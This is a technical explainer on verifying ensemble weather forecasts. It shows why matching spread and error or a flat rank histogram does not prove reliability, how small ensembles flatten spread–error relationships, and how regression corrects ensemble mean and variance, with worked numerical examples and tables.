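| Ensemble | −(mean bias)² | Variance bias | −2 × covariance bias | Sum | Spread and error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
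| Mean too low by 0.3, variance 1.09 | −0.09 | +0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Variance 4 | 0 | +3.00 | −3.00 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Variance 0.6 | 0 | −0.40 | +0.40 | 0 | 0.32 |

(The last column gives the value that the spread and the root-mean-square error of the mean share in a large ensemble.)

In the ensemble with variance 4, the covariance is 3.3 between two members and 1.8 between a member and the truth. The covariance excess is 1.5, and twice that offsets the variance excess of 3.

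A centre could produce the biased ensemble by widening its spread to make up for a bias, but most other checks would expose the fault. The truth usually lay in the upper part of the ensemble, the rank histogram was both sloped and domed, and the reliability budget showed too much spread after the bias was removed. The fault also appeared in the reliability diagram, which groups forecasts of an event, such as a temperature above a given threshold, by their probability and plots how often the event happened in each group. For a reliable ensemble with many members, the points lie on the diagonal, but in the biased ensemble the events happened more often than forecast.

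The other two ensembles passed every check except the reliability diagram, with flat rank histograms and a reliability budget of zero. In the ensemble with variance 4, the members exaggerate every departure from climatology. When the ensemble mean is 3, the truth is typically about 1.6, and only two or three of the 50 members are below that. The members reach high values so often that they give an average probability of 21 per cent to values in the top 5 per cent of the true climate. The reliability diagram showed that this event was heavily over-forecast and that the top third was over-forecast too.

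In the ensemble with variance 0.6, the members' forecasts are not extreme enough. When the ensemble mean is 1, the truth is typically 1.4, and only about five members are higher than that. The average forecast probability of a value in the top 5 per cent is 1.7 per cent, so the ensemble under-forecasts the extremes that many users want warnings about.

The histograms are flat because they combine different situations. With bell-shaped distributions, the truth's rank depends on its distance from the ensemble mean in units of the spread. In the ensemble with variance 4, this distance is tiny on days when the mean is near climatology, so the truth falls among the middle members. On days with an extreme mean, the truth falls among the members nearest climatology. Over all days, the distances have exactly the same distribution as in a reliable ensemble, so every rank occurs equally often. Dirkson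 and Buehner call such an ensemble unconditionally reliable, because the truth behaves like a member only when all cases are pooled.

They repeated the simulation for many combinations of parameters, keeping the correlation between member and truth at 0.8 and varying the members' climatological standard deviation from a quarter to four times the true one. Spread matched error along a curve of combinations, and the rank histogram and the reliability part of the CRPS also showed no problem there, but the ensemble was reliable at only one point on the curve. By the formula, spread also matches error when members have four times the true standard deviation and correlate with each other at 0.67.

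The reliability diagram separated the reliable point from the others only for events away from the centre of the climatological distribution. For the event of exceeding the median, the diagram depended on r − R but not on the variance bias, because multiplying every member's departure from climatology by the same positive number does not change the sign of any departure.

### The Canadian ensemble over the southeastern United States

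Simulations show only that the terms can cancel. Dirkson and Buehner found such cancellation in Canada's operational 20-member global ensemble. They compared its five-day forecasts of temperature at 925 hPa, about 750 metres up, for 00 UTC on dates between 12 July and 12 September, with the analysis of Canada's global single-forecast system. At five days the analysis error should matter little, especially where observations are dense.

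Over much of the southeastern United States, the members' climatological variance was substantially larger than the analysis's. The excess was about equal to twice the covariance bias, so the reliability budget did not differ significantly from zero. Someone looking only at the budget would have judged the spread there essentially perfect. At one representative place, after the average bias was removed, the analysis often fell among the members closest to climatology when the ensemble mean was far from climatology. The region's rank histogram was sloped because of a warm bias, and subtracting that bias made it roughly flat. The forecasts still gave too high a probability to temperatures in the top 5 per cent.

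One summer has only about 60 dates, and they are not independent, so the budget could have a moderate imbalance even if it does not differ significantly from zero. The excess probability of extremes is more direct evidence that something was wrong.

The variance and covariance biases had similar patterns across the map, and usually the same sign. Dirkson and Buehner do not settle on an explanation, but suspect it has to do with the starting state, which keeps the members close together and ties their covariance to their variance. Some cancellation is unavoidable when forecasts are good. Suppose that r and R are both 0.9, and that the only fault is that every member's departures from climatology are 25 per cent too large. The variance is then 56 per cent too large, and twice the covariance excess is also 56 per cent of the true variance. Spread therefore matches error exactly, and comparing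 the two does not reveal the fault.

The reliability diagram for the region also showed overconfidence in forecasts of temperatures above the median and in the top third. Dirkson and Buehner think this is probably because members there mostly correlated better with each other than with the truth. Using simulated forecasts that are reliable by construction, Spaeth and Roberts (2026) show in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* that small ensemble size alone can produce the same shape. Probabilities estimated from a few members are noisy, and the highest ones are partly high by chance, so the event happens less often than forecast.

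The ECMWF example is extreme. In ten-member reruns of past dates, the forecast probability that week 4's average temperature would fall in the middle third of the climate was mostly between 10 and 60 per cent, but the observed frequencies ranged only from 27 to 34 per cent. The effect is much weaker at five days. With 20 members correlated at 0.8, it flattens the curve for the median by about 3 per cent.

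### Too little spread that calls for less

Dirkson and Buehner show that an ensemble whose spread is smaller than its error may need less spread, although the usual conclusion is that it is underdispersive and needs more.

In their example, r = R = 0.9, as in the case above, but the members have twice the climatological standard deviation of the truth. If the truth varies by 5 degrees about its average, each member varies by 10. The ensemble's spread is 3.2 degrees and the error of its mean is 5.0 degrees, so the spread appears about a third too small. The rank histogram is U-shaped, which also suggests too little spread.

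On a day when the ensemble mean is 10 degrees above average, the ensemble in effect forecasts 10 ± 3.2 degrees. The truth on such days is 5 ± 1.6 degrees above average, so both the forecast departure and its uncertainty are twice as large as they should be. Halving every member's departure from climatology corrects both and makes the ensemble reliable. The spread falls from 3.2 to 1.6 degrees, and the error of the mean falls from 5.0 to 1.6.

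A forecaster who trusted the U-shaped histogram would instead add independent noise to every member until the spread reached 5.0 degrees, giving a forecast of 10 ± 5. Spread then matches error and the histogram is flat. But the members' climatological standard deviation has risen from 10 to 10.7 degrees, so it is further from the true value of 5 than before. The noise also lowers the correlation between members from 0.90 to 0.78, and that between a member and the truth from 0.90 to 0.84. The following values are for a large ensemble:

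| Forecast | Spread | Error of the mean | Average CRPS | Average probability given to the warmest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ensemble | 3.2° | 5.0° | 2.94° | 21% |
| Noise added | 5.0° | 5.0° | 2.82° | 22% |
| Departures halved | 1.6° | 1.6° | 0.89° | 5% |
| Climatology every day | 5.0° | 5.0° | 2.82° | 5% |

Adding noise improves the CRPS by 4 per cent, but the resulting forecast scores no better than issuing the climatological distribution every day. The ensemble contains enough information for a score three times as good. A centre that looked only at the improvement could easily conclude that adding noise was the right change.

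Whether the original ensemble is "underdispersive" depends partly on what the forecaster is allowed to change. The example comes from *On the Effect of Correlations on Rank Histograms*, by Marzban, Wang and colleagues. Daniel Wilks analysed it in 2011 and classified the ensemble as underdispersive, though he recognised that its members were too extreme on average. Marzban and colleagues had argued in an earlier version of their paper that forecasters should abandon the rank histogram. They withdrew that argument after Wilks showed that the histogram measures the ensemble's dispersion correctly even when the members correlate with each other and with the truth.

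If the ensemble mean has to stay as it is, a spread of 3.2 degrees is too small for an error of 5.0. If the forecaster can also rescale the mean, the same spread is twice as large as it should be. Dirkson and Buehner object to the label because people who tune ensembles read it as an instruction to add spread. The need for more spread is often the justification for inflating perturbations in data assimilation and for using random schemes in forecast models.

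To see how general the problem is, they calculated how much a full correction would change the spread for a wide range of variance and predictability biases, with correlations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 between member and truth. The correction rescales the ensemble mean and the members' departures from it by separate factors. When spread was larger than error, the correction always reduced the spread, so calling the ensemble "overdispersive" at least implies the right direction of change. When spread was smaller than error, increasing it was certain to be the right correction only if the members had the correct climatological variance, or if they had too little of it and also correlated better with each other than with the truth. In other cases, the correction could increase or reduce the spread.

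### Three numbers for each place

Dirkson and Buehner propose replacing the spread–error comparison with three separate statistics, which they call the mean–variance–predictability decomposition. A centre calculates them for each place and lead time over a set of past forecasts:

- The mean bias is the average of all the members minus the average of the observations.
- The variance bias is the climatological variance of the members minus that of the truth. The variance of the truth is the variance of the observations minus their error variance.
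- The predictability bias is r − R, with the same correction for observation error in R.

Correcting for observation error can make a large difference. If the true variance is 9 square degrees and the observations have an error variance of 1, the observed variance is 10, and without the correction a perfect ensemble would seem to vary too little from date to date. The new statistics, like the reliability budget, therefore depend on an accurate estimate of observation error.

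Using correlations in the third statistic separates faults in the model's climate from faults in its predictability. In the example with doubled departures, the covariances differ even though members predict the truth as well as they predict each other. The three statistics are 0, +75 square degrees and 0, which shows that the members should be scaled down. After the mistaken inflation they are 0, +90 square degrees and −0.06, so the climate and predictability faults have both grown even though spread matches error.

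An ensemble that has no mean bias, the right climatological variance and a spread that matches its error also satisfies the covariance condition, because no other term in the decomposition could offset a covariance error. Adding a variance check to the old comparison of spread and error would therefore detect unreliability as well as the new statistics do. The advantage of the new statistics is that they better show what to correct when the ensemble fails.

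Roberts and Leutbecher show that, in long-range forecasts, anomalies based on a few past years distort both the climatological variances and the agreement of spread and error. With five years of reruns and a lead time so long that nothing is predictable, the observed variance comes out 20 per cent too small. The members' variance hardly changes, because the average over many members is much steadier, so a perfect ensemble appears to have 25 per cent too much variance. Dirkson and Buehner avoid this by measuring each member's variance about its own average.

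### What the argument assumes

The formula for the difference between spread and error does not require bell-shaped distributions, but the results for the rank histogram and the CRPS do. Rainfall has a lopsided distribution with many zeros, so a flat histogram may be harder or easier to get by accident, and means, variances and covariances do not describe the distribution completely. An ensemble could pass all three new checks and still give wrong probabilities of heavy rain.

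The argument also assumes that the members are exchangeable with each other, which rules out multi-model ensembles whose models have different biases, and that the differences between members and truth are constant over the test period. A bias of 1 degree that changes sign from date to date, regardless of the weather, averages out of the mean bias, as it does in the reliability budget. It also raises the variance and covariance of the members by 1 square degree, so their climate appears too variable in the decomposition. Scaling down every member in response would not address the actual fault, which is the changing bias.

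### Earlier warnings and later use

Meteorologists had known for years that a flat histogram and matching spread do not prove reliability. In *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001), Hamill built a flat histogram from three kinds of unreliable forecast, two with opposite biases and one with too much spread. He also warned that a U shape can come from biases that change with the situation, and that an ensemble with a flat histogram at every grid point may still be unreliable for combinations of points if its covariances between them are wrong. In 2008 Bishop and Shanley produced a flat histogram with too much climatological variance, as Dirkson and Buehner later did, and showed that the fault appeared when they sorted the forecasts by how extreme the ensemble mean was.

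Johnson and Bowler wrote in 2009 that the remedy for the spread–error comparison is to check the climatological variance as well. Marzban and colleagues did so for ten-member forecasts of temperature and wind 48 hours ahead at 90 US weather stations, on 1,387 dates from 1987 to 2005. They compared the quantiles of the forecasts directly with those of the observations. At some stations the forecasts were unreliable because of bias or a climatological variance that was too large or too small, while at others the whole shape of the distribution was different.

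Dirkson and Buehner add to these warnings a formula that explains why comparing spread with error is not sufficient, and they show that a lack of spread can be a false sign. Neither result seems to have drawn a published objection as of December 2026. Centres still routinely report spread against error, the practice they criticise.

Spaeth and Roberts list equal climatological variances among the requirements for reliability, along with an unbiased mean and spread that matches error. They add that meeting all three is still not enough for someone who has to act on a single forecast. *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in large-ensemble subseasonal forecasts* (2024) examines ensembles whose mean correlates better with the truth than with their own members. It finds that this does not happen in a system that meets both the variance and the spread–error criteria.

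Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, use similar conditions as a constraint when adjusting the random noise in a machine-learning weather model during a forecast. They require members and truth to have the same mean and the same mean square, and the average product of two members to equal the average product of a member and the truth. They average the differences over many start dates before squaring them, because a single forecast can differ from the truth in these ways without being unreliable. In a test with 30 members on 60 start dates from 2022, dropping the constraint improved their main forecast score by 0.4 per cent, but raised the combined measure of the three differences from 59 to 114 per cent of the limit they had set for a reliable ensemble.

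## Whether a wide spread on a given day means a larger error

A wide spread makes a large error more likely but does not guarantee one, even when the ensemble is perfectly reliable. Suppose that a large, reliable ensemble has a spread of 1 degree on Monday and 3 degrees on Tuesday, and that errors follow a bell curve. Over many such pairs of days, Tuesday's forecast has the larger error about 80 per cent of the time. If Tuesday's spread were only 30 per cent wider than Monday's, Tuesday's error would be larger in only 58 per cent of pairs.

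A single outcome can neither confirm nor refute the spread forecast for that day. When the spread is 3 degrees, the ensemble mean is within 1 degree of the truth on about 26 per cent of days and more than 5 degrees away on about 10 per cent. Van Schaeybroeck (2015), in *A probabilistic approach to forecast the uncertainty with ensemble spread*, notes that the error for a given spread varies considerably even when forecasts are perfectly reliable. Vannitsem and Van Schaeybroeck (2014), in *Verification of the Forecast Errors Based on Ensemble Spread*, therefore treat the spread as a forecast of the probabilities of different errors, not of the error itself.

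### Sorting forecasts by their spread

Forecasters can test such a forecast by collecting many cases with about the same spread and comparing that spread with the root-mean-square error of those cases. Leutbecher and Palmer did this for 89 ECMWF ensemble forecasts of 500 hPa height from February to April 2006. They paired the spread with the error of the ensemble mean at 2,160 grid points between 35°N and 65°N, which gave 192,240 pairs. They sorted the pairs by spread, divided them into 20 equal groups, and calculated the average spread and the root-mean-square error in each.

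The error rose with the spread at all three lead times examined (2, 5 and 10 days). At day 5, the error in the group with the widest spread was about 4.5 times the error in the group with the narrowest. At days 5 and 10, the spread also predicted the size of the error fairly accurately.

Some of that factor of 4.5 comes from geography, because forecasts are always less certain over some regions than over others. An ensemble could do well on this test by reproducing the same map of uncertainty every day. Leutbecher and Palmer removed this effect by dividing the heights at each grid point by the average spread there over the three months. The ratio at day 5 fell to about 2.7, which measures how much the expected error changed with time at a typical place. A small part of this ratio may still reflect the change of season from February to April.

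The spread matched the error less well at day 2. Where the spread was wide, the error was systematically smaller than the spread, and where it was narrow, the error was larger. The spread was wider in the less certain cases, but it exaggerated the differences between them. Sorting cases by a spread from only 50 members causes some of this exaggeration by chance, as explained below, but it would do the same at day 5, when the match was good. The starting perturbations are a more likely cause. Leutbecher and Palmer expected improvements from better representation of errors in the starting state and the model, and from statistical correction.

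Toth, Zhu and Marchok (2000), in *On the Ability of Ensembles to Distinguish between Forecasts*, sorted forecasts by agreement among the members instead. They used 14 members of the US ensemble from March to May 1997, again for 500 hPa height. At each grid point they divided the possible heights into ten ranges, each equally likely in the climate of that place and month. The forecast was the range that contained the most members, and it succeeded if the analysed height fell in that range. A random guess would succeed 10 per cent of the time.

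| Lead time | Success rate, 10–15% of cases with most agreement | Success rate, 10–15% of cases with least agreement | Success rate of the single high-resolution forecast, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 92% | 36% | 65% |
| 4 days | 71% | 17% | 34% |
| 12 days | 35% | 11% | 15% |

The least certain one-day forecasts were about as successful as average four-day forecasts and the most certain twelve-day forecasts. The gap in success rates is not entirely due to spread, because the highest and lowest of the ten ranges have no outer limit. When the members forecast a very unusual height, they may all fall in one of these ranges even though they differ widely.

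Toth, Zhu and Marchok also argue that a narrow spread is more informative than a wide one. A wide spread means that the atmosphere would strongly amplify a typical error in the starting state, but the actual starting error is small on some days. They suggest reading the spread as an upper bound on the error. The bound cannot be strict, because a reliable ensemble with bell-shaped errors has an error larger than its spread on about a third of days.

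### Why spread and error correlate weakly

Many studies have checked ensembles more directly, by correlating the spread with the absolute error over many individual forecasts. This correlation is low even when nothing is wrong with the ensemble. Let σ be the true standard deviation of the error on a given day, and write the error itself as σz, where z is a random number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect and very large ensemble gives σ exactly but contains no information about z. The correlation between σ and the absolute error is then

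r = √(2/π) × √[(1 − g) / (1 − 2g/π)], with g = (average σ)² / (average σ²).

If the spread is the same every day, g is 1 and the correlation is zero, however good the ensemble. As the spread varies more from day to day, g falls and the correlation rises towards its upper limit of √(2/π), about 0.80.

Houtekamer worked out this limit in 1993 for spreads whose logarithms follow a bell curve. Grimit and Mass, in *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty*, extended the model to ensembles of limited size, simulating 10,000 forecasts for each setting. In real ensembles, they say, the logarithm of the spread typically has a standard deviation between 0.3 and 0.5. For a perfect and very large ensemble, the formula gives:

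| Standard deviation of log-spread | Spread on the middle two thirds of days, relative to its median | Correlation with absolute error | Share of the error's variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 to 1.11 | 0.13 | 2% |
| 0.3 | 0.74 to 1.35 | 0.36 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 0.61 to 1.65 | 0.53 | 28% |
| 0.9 | 0.41 to 2.46 | 0.70 | 49% |
| No limit | – | 0.80 | 64% |

The ceiling also depends on how a study measures spread and error. The correlation between ensemble variance and squared error can be at most 1/√3, or about 0.58, because a few very large errors dominate the squared errors. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore close to the ceiling for variances but well below it for standard deviations.

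### The correlations that meteorologists have measured

Grimit and Mass list more than a dozen earlier studies, on subjects from tropical cyclone tracks to thundery rain, and report that the correlations between spread and error generally did not exceed 0.6 to 0.7. Correlations near 0.7 are higher than a perfect ensemble would reach at a single place if its log-spread had a standard deviation of 0.5. They may come from pooling regions or seasons with very different uncertainty, which makes the spread vary more.

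*A comparison of predictors of the error of weather forecasts* (Roulston, 2005) separated variation between places from variation over time at each place. It used ECMWF forecasts for North America through 2004 and measured the error of the control forecast. With all places and days pooled, the correlation between spread and absolute error for 500 hPa height was 0.43 at four days. When each grid point was examined separately, to exclude fixed differences between places, the spread explained 12 to 16 per cent of the variance of the error in 500 hPa height at lead times of four, seven and ten days. For temperature near the ground, it explained 11 to 12 per cent.

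These shares correspond to correlations of 0.33 to 0.40, about what a perfect ensemble would reach if its log-spread had a standard deviation of 0.3. The comparison is approximate because Roulston did not report how much the spread varied at each point.

Roulston also tested two predictors that need no ensemble. The average error of the control forecast over the previous 30 days explained 4 to 6 per cent of the variance at a given grid point. The steepness of the forecast field, which matters because misplacing a weather system causes larger errors where the field is steep, explained 2 to 8 per cent. Both did worse than the spread, but adding them helped for temperature. At four days, the three together explained 15.5 per cent, compared with 10.8 per cent for the spread alone.

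The highest possible correlation between spread and error depends on how much the spread varies, so the correlation should also differ from place to place. In *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, Whitaker and Loughe (1998) found that the relationship in the US ensemble tended to be stronger where spread varied more from day to day. A low correlation in some region may therefore mean only that its predictability hardly changes.

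Because the maximum possible correlation between spread and error varies, Hopson, Weiss and Webster, in *Verifying the Relationship between Ensemble Forecast Spread and Skill*, estimated it from the ensemble itself. They treated a randomly chosen member as the truth and calculated the correlation that a perfect ensemble would have. For ECMWF rainfall forecasts over the Brahmaputra catchment, one to ten days ahead, the measured correlations were between 0.33 and 0.41, and those for a perfect ensemble were between 0.49 and 0.68. The ensemble reached between a half and three quarters of the possible correlation, and it came closer to the maximum at longer lead times.

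A simple statistical model that made the expected error depend on the forecast rain amount came closer still. Heavy rain is harder to forecast to the millimetre than drizzle, so the forecast amount gives part of the same information as the spread. When Hopson and colleagues instead grouped the forecasts by spread and averaged the errors in each group, the statistical model was slightly better at short lead times and slightly worse at long ones.

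Statistical correction can also reduce the variation that makes the spread useful. Hopson (2014), in *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship*, examined temperature forecasts for the western United States and forecasts of the flow of the Brahmaputra. Correction could make the relationship between spread and error as reliable as in a perfect ensemble, but this removed some of the information that the varying spread might have contained.

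### How small ensembles flatten the relationship

Grouping days by spread avoids the low correlation but introduces the same bias that flattens reliability diagrams for small ensembles. The group with the widest spreads includes ordinary days on which the members scattered widely by chance, which lowers its average error. The same effect raises the average error of the group with the narrowest spreads. For the same reason, a line fitted to squared error against ensemble variance has a slope less than 1 even for a perfect ensemble.

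Spaeth and Roberts derived how much less. Let V be the true variance on a given day and s² the variance of the N members, with divisor N − 1. Then s² = V + n, where n is the sampling error, which averages zero and is unrelated to V. Once the squared error has been multiplied by N/(N + 1) to correct for the number of members, its expected value is V. The fitted slope is the covariance of s² and the squared error, divided by the variance of s². Since n contributes nothing to the covariance, this becomes

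slope = Var(V) / [Var(V) + Var(n)].

For a bell curve, Var(n) is the average of 2V²/(N − 1). In Spaeth and Roberts's medium case, V follows a chi-squared distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, scaled to an average of 1. The variance of V is 2/30, or 0.067, so the average of V² is 1.067. With 11 members, Var(n) is 2 × 1.067/10 = 0.213, and the slope is 0.067/(0.067 + 0.213) = 0.24.

| Members | Slope, medium case | Rise in expected squared error when the ensemble variance is 50% above average | Slope if log-spread has a standard deviation of 0.3 |
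|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 12% | 0.60 |
| 51 | 0.61 | 30% | 0.88 |
| 250 | 0.89 | 44% | 0.97 |

The last column is much closer to 1 because the spread varies more. In the medium case, the standard deviation of the log-spread is only about 0.13, less than half the lowest value that Grimit and Mass report. The flattening is therefore worst where predictability changes little from day to day.

Meteorologists had noticed the effect before. Roulston warned that sorting forecasts by spread puts those whose spread is too narrow by chance at the low end and those whose spread is too wide by chance at the high end. In *Investigation of the Linear Variance Calibration Using an Idealized Stochastic Ensemble*, Kolczynski, Stauffer and colleagues measured the slope for a simulated perfect ensemble of wind forecasts. With 20 members the slope was 0.71, compared with 0.70 from the formula for their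 set-up, and it came close to 1 only with more than 200 members.

They had earlier found a slope of 0.50 for real short-range forecasts of low-level wind from the US ensemble. Taken at face value, this would mean the ensemble exaggerates the differences between calm and uncertain situations by a factor of two. The simulation suggests that part of this exaggeration is sampling error, which a better model would not remove.

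Spaeth and Roberts need no observations to estimate the slope that a perfect ensemble of a given size would have. They calculate it as 1 − Var(n)/Var(s²), estimating Var(n) from the members themselves and using their fourth moments so that the members need not follow a bell curve. They tested the estimate on ECMWF's ten-member reruns of forecasts for January to April of 2005 to 2024, using the average temperature two metres above the ground in week 4.

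The first test treated each member in turn as the truth and the other nine as the ensemble. The slopes were well below 1 even though these forecasts were reliable by construction, and the map of slopes matched the map of estimates with a pattern correlation above 0.99. The second test used temperatures from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather, as the truth. The slopes became noisier but kept the same large-scale pattern, and they differed significantly from the estimate over only about 15 per cent of the area.

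This result is good but not perfect, since about 5 per cent of the area would differ by chance. The test is also weak because, as Spaeth and Roberts acknowledge, sampling error in a nine-member ensemble pushes the slope far below 1 whether or not the ensemble is reliable, which makes a real fault harder to see. A fault can also raise the slope above 1, for example when a model responds too weakly to a predictable influence such as El Niño.

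The correction matters when a centre uses reruns to interpret its current forecasts. In the medium case, the slope is 0.24 for ECMWF's 11-member reruns but 0.76 for its 101-member real-time ensemble. A forecaster who took the slope from the reruns would give a wide real-time spread far too little weight.

Spaeth and Roberts also recommend calculating the slope separately for each place and season, then averaging. Pooling the data first makes the spread vary more and brings the slope closer to 1, but much of that variation is only the difference between places and seasons, such as Siberia in winter and a tropical ocean. Flattening does not arise if forecasters group the cases by something other than the spread. For example, it does not affect Rodwell's comparison between forecasts that started with a trough over the Rocky Mountains and all other forecasts.

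### Does a varying spread improve the forecast?

Feng and colleagues argue that the control forecast is more useful than the ensemble, and they see little value in a spread that varies from day to day. They write that this variation explains only about 10 per cent of the day-to-day variability of the error and has no effect on the CRPS. They also found no evidence that anyone uses the relationship between spread and error in practice.

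The figure of 10 per cent agrees well with Roulston's measurements, but it is a poor basis for judging an ensemble, because even a perfect one would not do much better. Suppose that the log-spread of a perfect ensemble has a standard deviation of 0.24. The root-mean-square error in the 5 per cent of cases with the widest spread is then 2.7 times that in the 5 per cent with the narrowest, the same ratio as in ECMWF's test at day 5. Yet the spread explains only 9 per cent of the variance of the absolute error. The percentage is small because a single error is hard to predict, even when its expected size changes nearly threefold.

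The claim about the CRPS is wrong as a general statement. Take a place where the true standard deviation of the errors alternates between 1 degree on quiet days and 3 degrees on volatile ones, and suppose that the ensemble mean is always at the centre of the distribution. Each forecast is a bell curve around that mean, and only its width differs:

| Spread in the forecast | Average spread | Average CRPS |
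|---|---|---|
| 1° on quiet days, 3° on volatile days | 2° | 1.13° |
| 2° every day | 2° | 1.20° |
| √5° (2.24°) every day | 2.24° | 1.21° |
| 1° or 3° at random | 2° | 1.26° |
| 3° on quiet days, 1° on volatile days | 2° | 1.39° |

The forecasts with an average spread of 2 degrees have four different scores, so the CRPS cannot depend only on the average spread, as Feng and colleagues state. In every row except the second, the average variance equals the average squared error, which is 5 square degrees. The last forecast would therefore do as well as the first in the usual comparison of spread with error.

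Feng and colleagues cite a formula by Hans Hersbach that splits the average CRPS into parts, including the average width of each gap between neighbouring members and the frequency with which the truth falls below that gap. But days with a wide gap count more towards this frequency, so it changes if the same spreads occur on different days.

The gain from the correct spreads is modest, about 7 per cent over the constant spread of √5 degrees. A fairer comparison is with a forecast that uses the full distribution of past errors every day, which here is an equal mixture of the two bell curves. That forecast scores 1.19, which reduces the gain to about 6 per cent. Grimit and Mass made the same comparison with a simulated perfect ensemble of 50 members whose log-spread had a standard deviation of 0.5, and also found a gain of 6 per cent. With a standard deviation of 0.3, a very large perfect ensemble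 would gain only about 2 per cent.

Even a 2 per cent gain is more than an ensemble gets from doubling its size from 50 to 100 members. But Feng and colleagues are right that most of an ensemble's advantage over a single forecast in this score comes from averaging the members, which can reduce the error far more than a varying spread could.

Users who act at a threshold can also benefit more from the correct spread than an average over all outcomes shows. In this example, the night is more than 4 degrees colder than the ensemble mean on 9 per cent of volatile nights and practically never on quiet ones, but a constant spread of √5 degrees gives a probability of 4 per cent every night. A fruit grower whose protection costs a fifteenth of the possible loss would never protect the crop if they used the constant spread. With the correct spreads, the grower would protect it only on volatile nights,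 which lowers their average cost by about a quarter.

Feng and colleagues also suspect that spread and error are related at least partly because both depend on how far the control forecast is from the climatological average. If so, a user could estimate the uncertainty from the control alone. The statistical model for the Brahmaputra supports this for rainfall. For 500 hPa height, Roulston found that two other easily computed predictors added little predictive value beyond the spread, but did not test the distance from climatology. Leutbecher and Palmer's normalised test does not settle the question either, because dividing by each place's average spread removes the effect of geography but not of unusual weather. A direct test would group forecasts by the control's distance from climatology and check whether spread still predicts error within each group.

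Toth, Zhu and Marchok proposed a map for forecasters that compares the agreement among ensemble members at each place with their agreement over the previous 30 days. This shows that the relationship between spread and error can be made into a forecasting product, but not that the product improved anyone's decisions. Toth also co-wrote the 2024 paper casting doubt on the relationship's value.

### Where the spread is most informative

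The spread is most useful on days when it is far from its usual value. When it is close to average, the forecast distribution is close to the distribution of past errors, and the ensemble adds little to a fixed allowance for error. In the simulations by Grimit and Mass, CRPS improved most when the spread was very wide or very narrow and least in between. Whitaker and Loughe point out that this is hard to confirm for a single place, because it takes a large sample to establish which spreads are extreme there. The widest 5 per cent of spreads in a 90-day winter, for example, come from only four or five days.

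Whether a wide spread means a larger error depends partly on location, because the spread varies more in some regions than in others. NOAA's *The relationship between spread and skill in the operational NCEP ensemble forecasts* describes a study that used a simplified five-level model to calculate how fast small errors would have grown in 21 winters of observed weather. At three days, the spread of the winds near the jet stream varied most over the eastern Pacific and the eastern Atlantic, where large-scale patterns repeatedly strengthen, weaken and shift the jets. The standard deviation of the log-spread there was above 0.28, enough for a perfect ensemble to reach a correlation of about 0.34 between spread and error. The real variation may be larger, because the spread in the model changed only with the growth of errors and not with the quality of the analysis. In the week-4 temperature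 forecasts of Spaeth and Roberts, the slopes were larger over land than over the oceans, and larger in the region of the tropical Pacific affected by El Niño.

The spread is most useful for judging a given day's error at intermediate lead times. It was less reliable at day 2 in ECMWF's 2006 test, and at long lead times it varies less from day to day because of saturation. The Brahmaputra forecasts show both tendencies, since at longer lead times the spread matched the errors better but varied less relative to its size.

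An ensemble can also show how errors at different places are related, which a fixed allowance for error at each place cannot. A power company that supplies two cities needs to know whether both are likely to be colder than forecast on the same day, because the errors in demand would then add up instead of cancelling. Roulston multiplied the errors of the control forecast at pairs of grid points and tried to predict the products. For 500 hPa height at ten days, the covariance of the ensemble members explained 23 per cent of the variation in these products, and the average product over the previous 30 forecasts explained 5 per cent. For temperature near the ground, the figures were 15 and 3 per cent. At four days, the ensemble's advantage for temperature was small, at 4.8 per cent against 4.1.

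## Estimating mean and spread from past forecast errors

A forecasting centre can use its past forecasts, and records of the weather that followed, to correct the mean and spread of its ensemble. Feng and colleagues suggest instead estimating the uncertainty of a single forecast from the errors of earlier ones, without running an ensemble. Both approaches work only to the extent that future errors resemble past ones.

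### Regression on the ensemble mean and variance

The best-known correction replaces the members with a bell curve whose centre and width depend on the ensemble:

mean = a + b × (ensemble mean),
variance = c + d × (ensemble variance).

Meteorologists call this method nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression, or ensemble model output statistics. The coefficients a and b remove a constant bias and scale down exaggerated departures, c adds the same uncertainty every day, and d sets the weight given to the ensemble's variance. In Dirkson and Buehner's example with doubled departures, where comparing spread with error gave the wrong diagnosis, the right coefficients for a large ensemble are a = 0, b = 0.5, c = 0 and d = 0.25.

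Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2005), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, chose the coefficients that give the lowest average CRPS over recent forecasts. For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and an outcome y, the score has a formula:

CRPS = σ{z[2Φ(z) − 1] + 2φ(z) − 1/√π}, with z = (y − μ)/σ.

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under it to the left of z. The fit then goes as follows:

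1. Collect the ensemble forecasts and observations from the latest 40 days that have both.
2. Start from a guess for the coefficients, such as those of an earlier fit.
3. Calculate the CRPS for each past forecast and average the results.
4. Let a search program adjust the coefficients until the average stops falling, without allowing c or d to become negative.
5. Apply the coefficients to today's ensemble, and repeat the fit tomorrow.

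The five members from earlier have a mean of 15 °C and a variance of 14.5. If the fit gave a = 1, b = 0.9, c = 2 and d = 0.8, the corrected forecast has a mean of 14.5 °C and a variance of 13.6, so its standard deviation is 3.7 degrees. If the temperature turns out to be 12 °C, the corrected forecast scores 1.51, against 1.56 for the raw members. A difference on one day means little, and the search uses only the average score. Depending on the first guess, the search can also stop at coefficients that are not the best.

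Gneiting and colleagues tested the method on 48-hour forecasts for the north-western United States and British Columbia, covering 39 days between 24 April and 30 June 2000. The University of Washington made the five members by running one regional model from five different analyses. Because this made the members distinguishable, the regression gave each its own weight in place of the single b. With one common weight, the scores were up to 7 per cent worse, though one b is enough for members that differ only by random perturbations. Each forecast had an interval that should contain the observation in two thirds of cases. For an ensemble this was the range of the five members, and for the regression it was the central two thirds of the bell curve.

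| Forecast | Pressure: observations inside | Pressure: average width | Pressure: CRPS | Temperature: observations inside | Temperature: average width | Temperature: CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 54% | 3.9 hPa | 1.61 | 29% | 2.6° | 2.07 |
| Each member corrected for bias | 41% | 2.8 hPa | 1.66 | 31% | 2.4° | 1.89 |
| Regression | 66% | 4.7 hPa | 1.39 | 69% | 5.4° | 1.61 |

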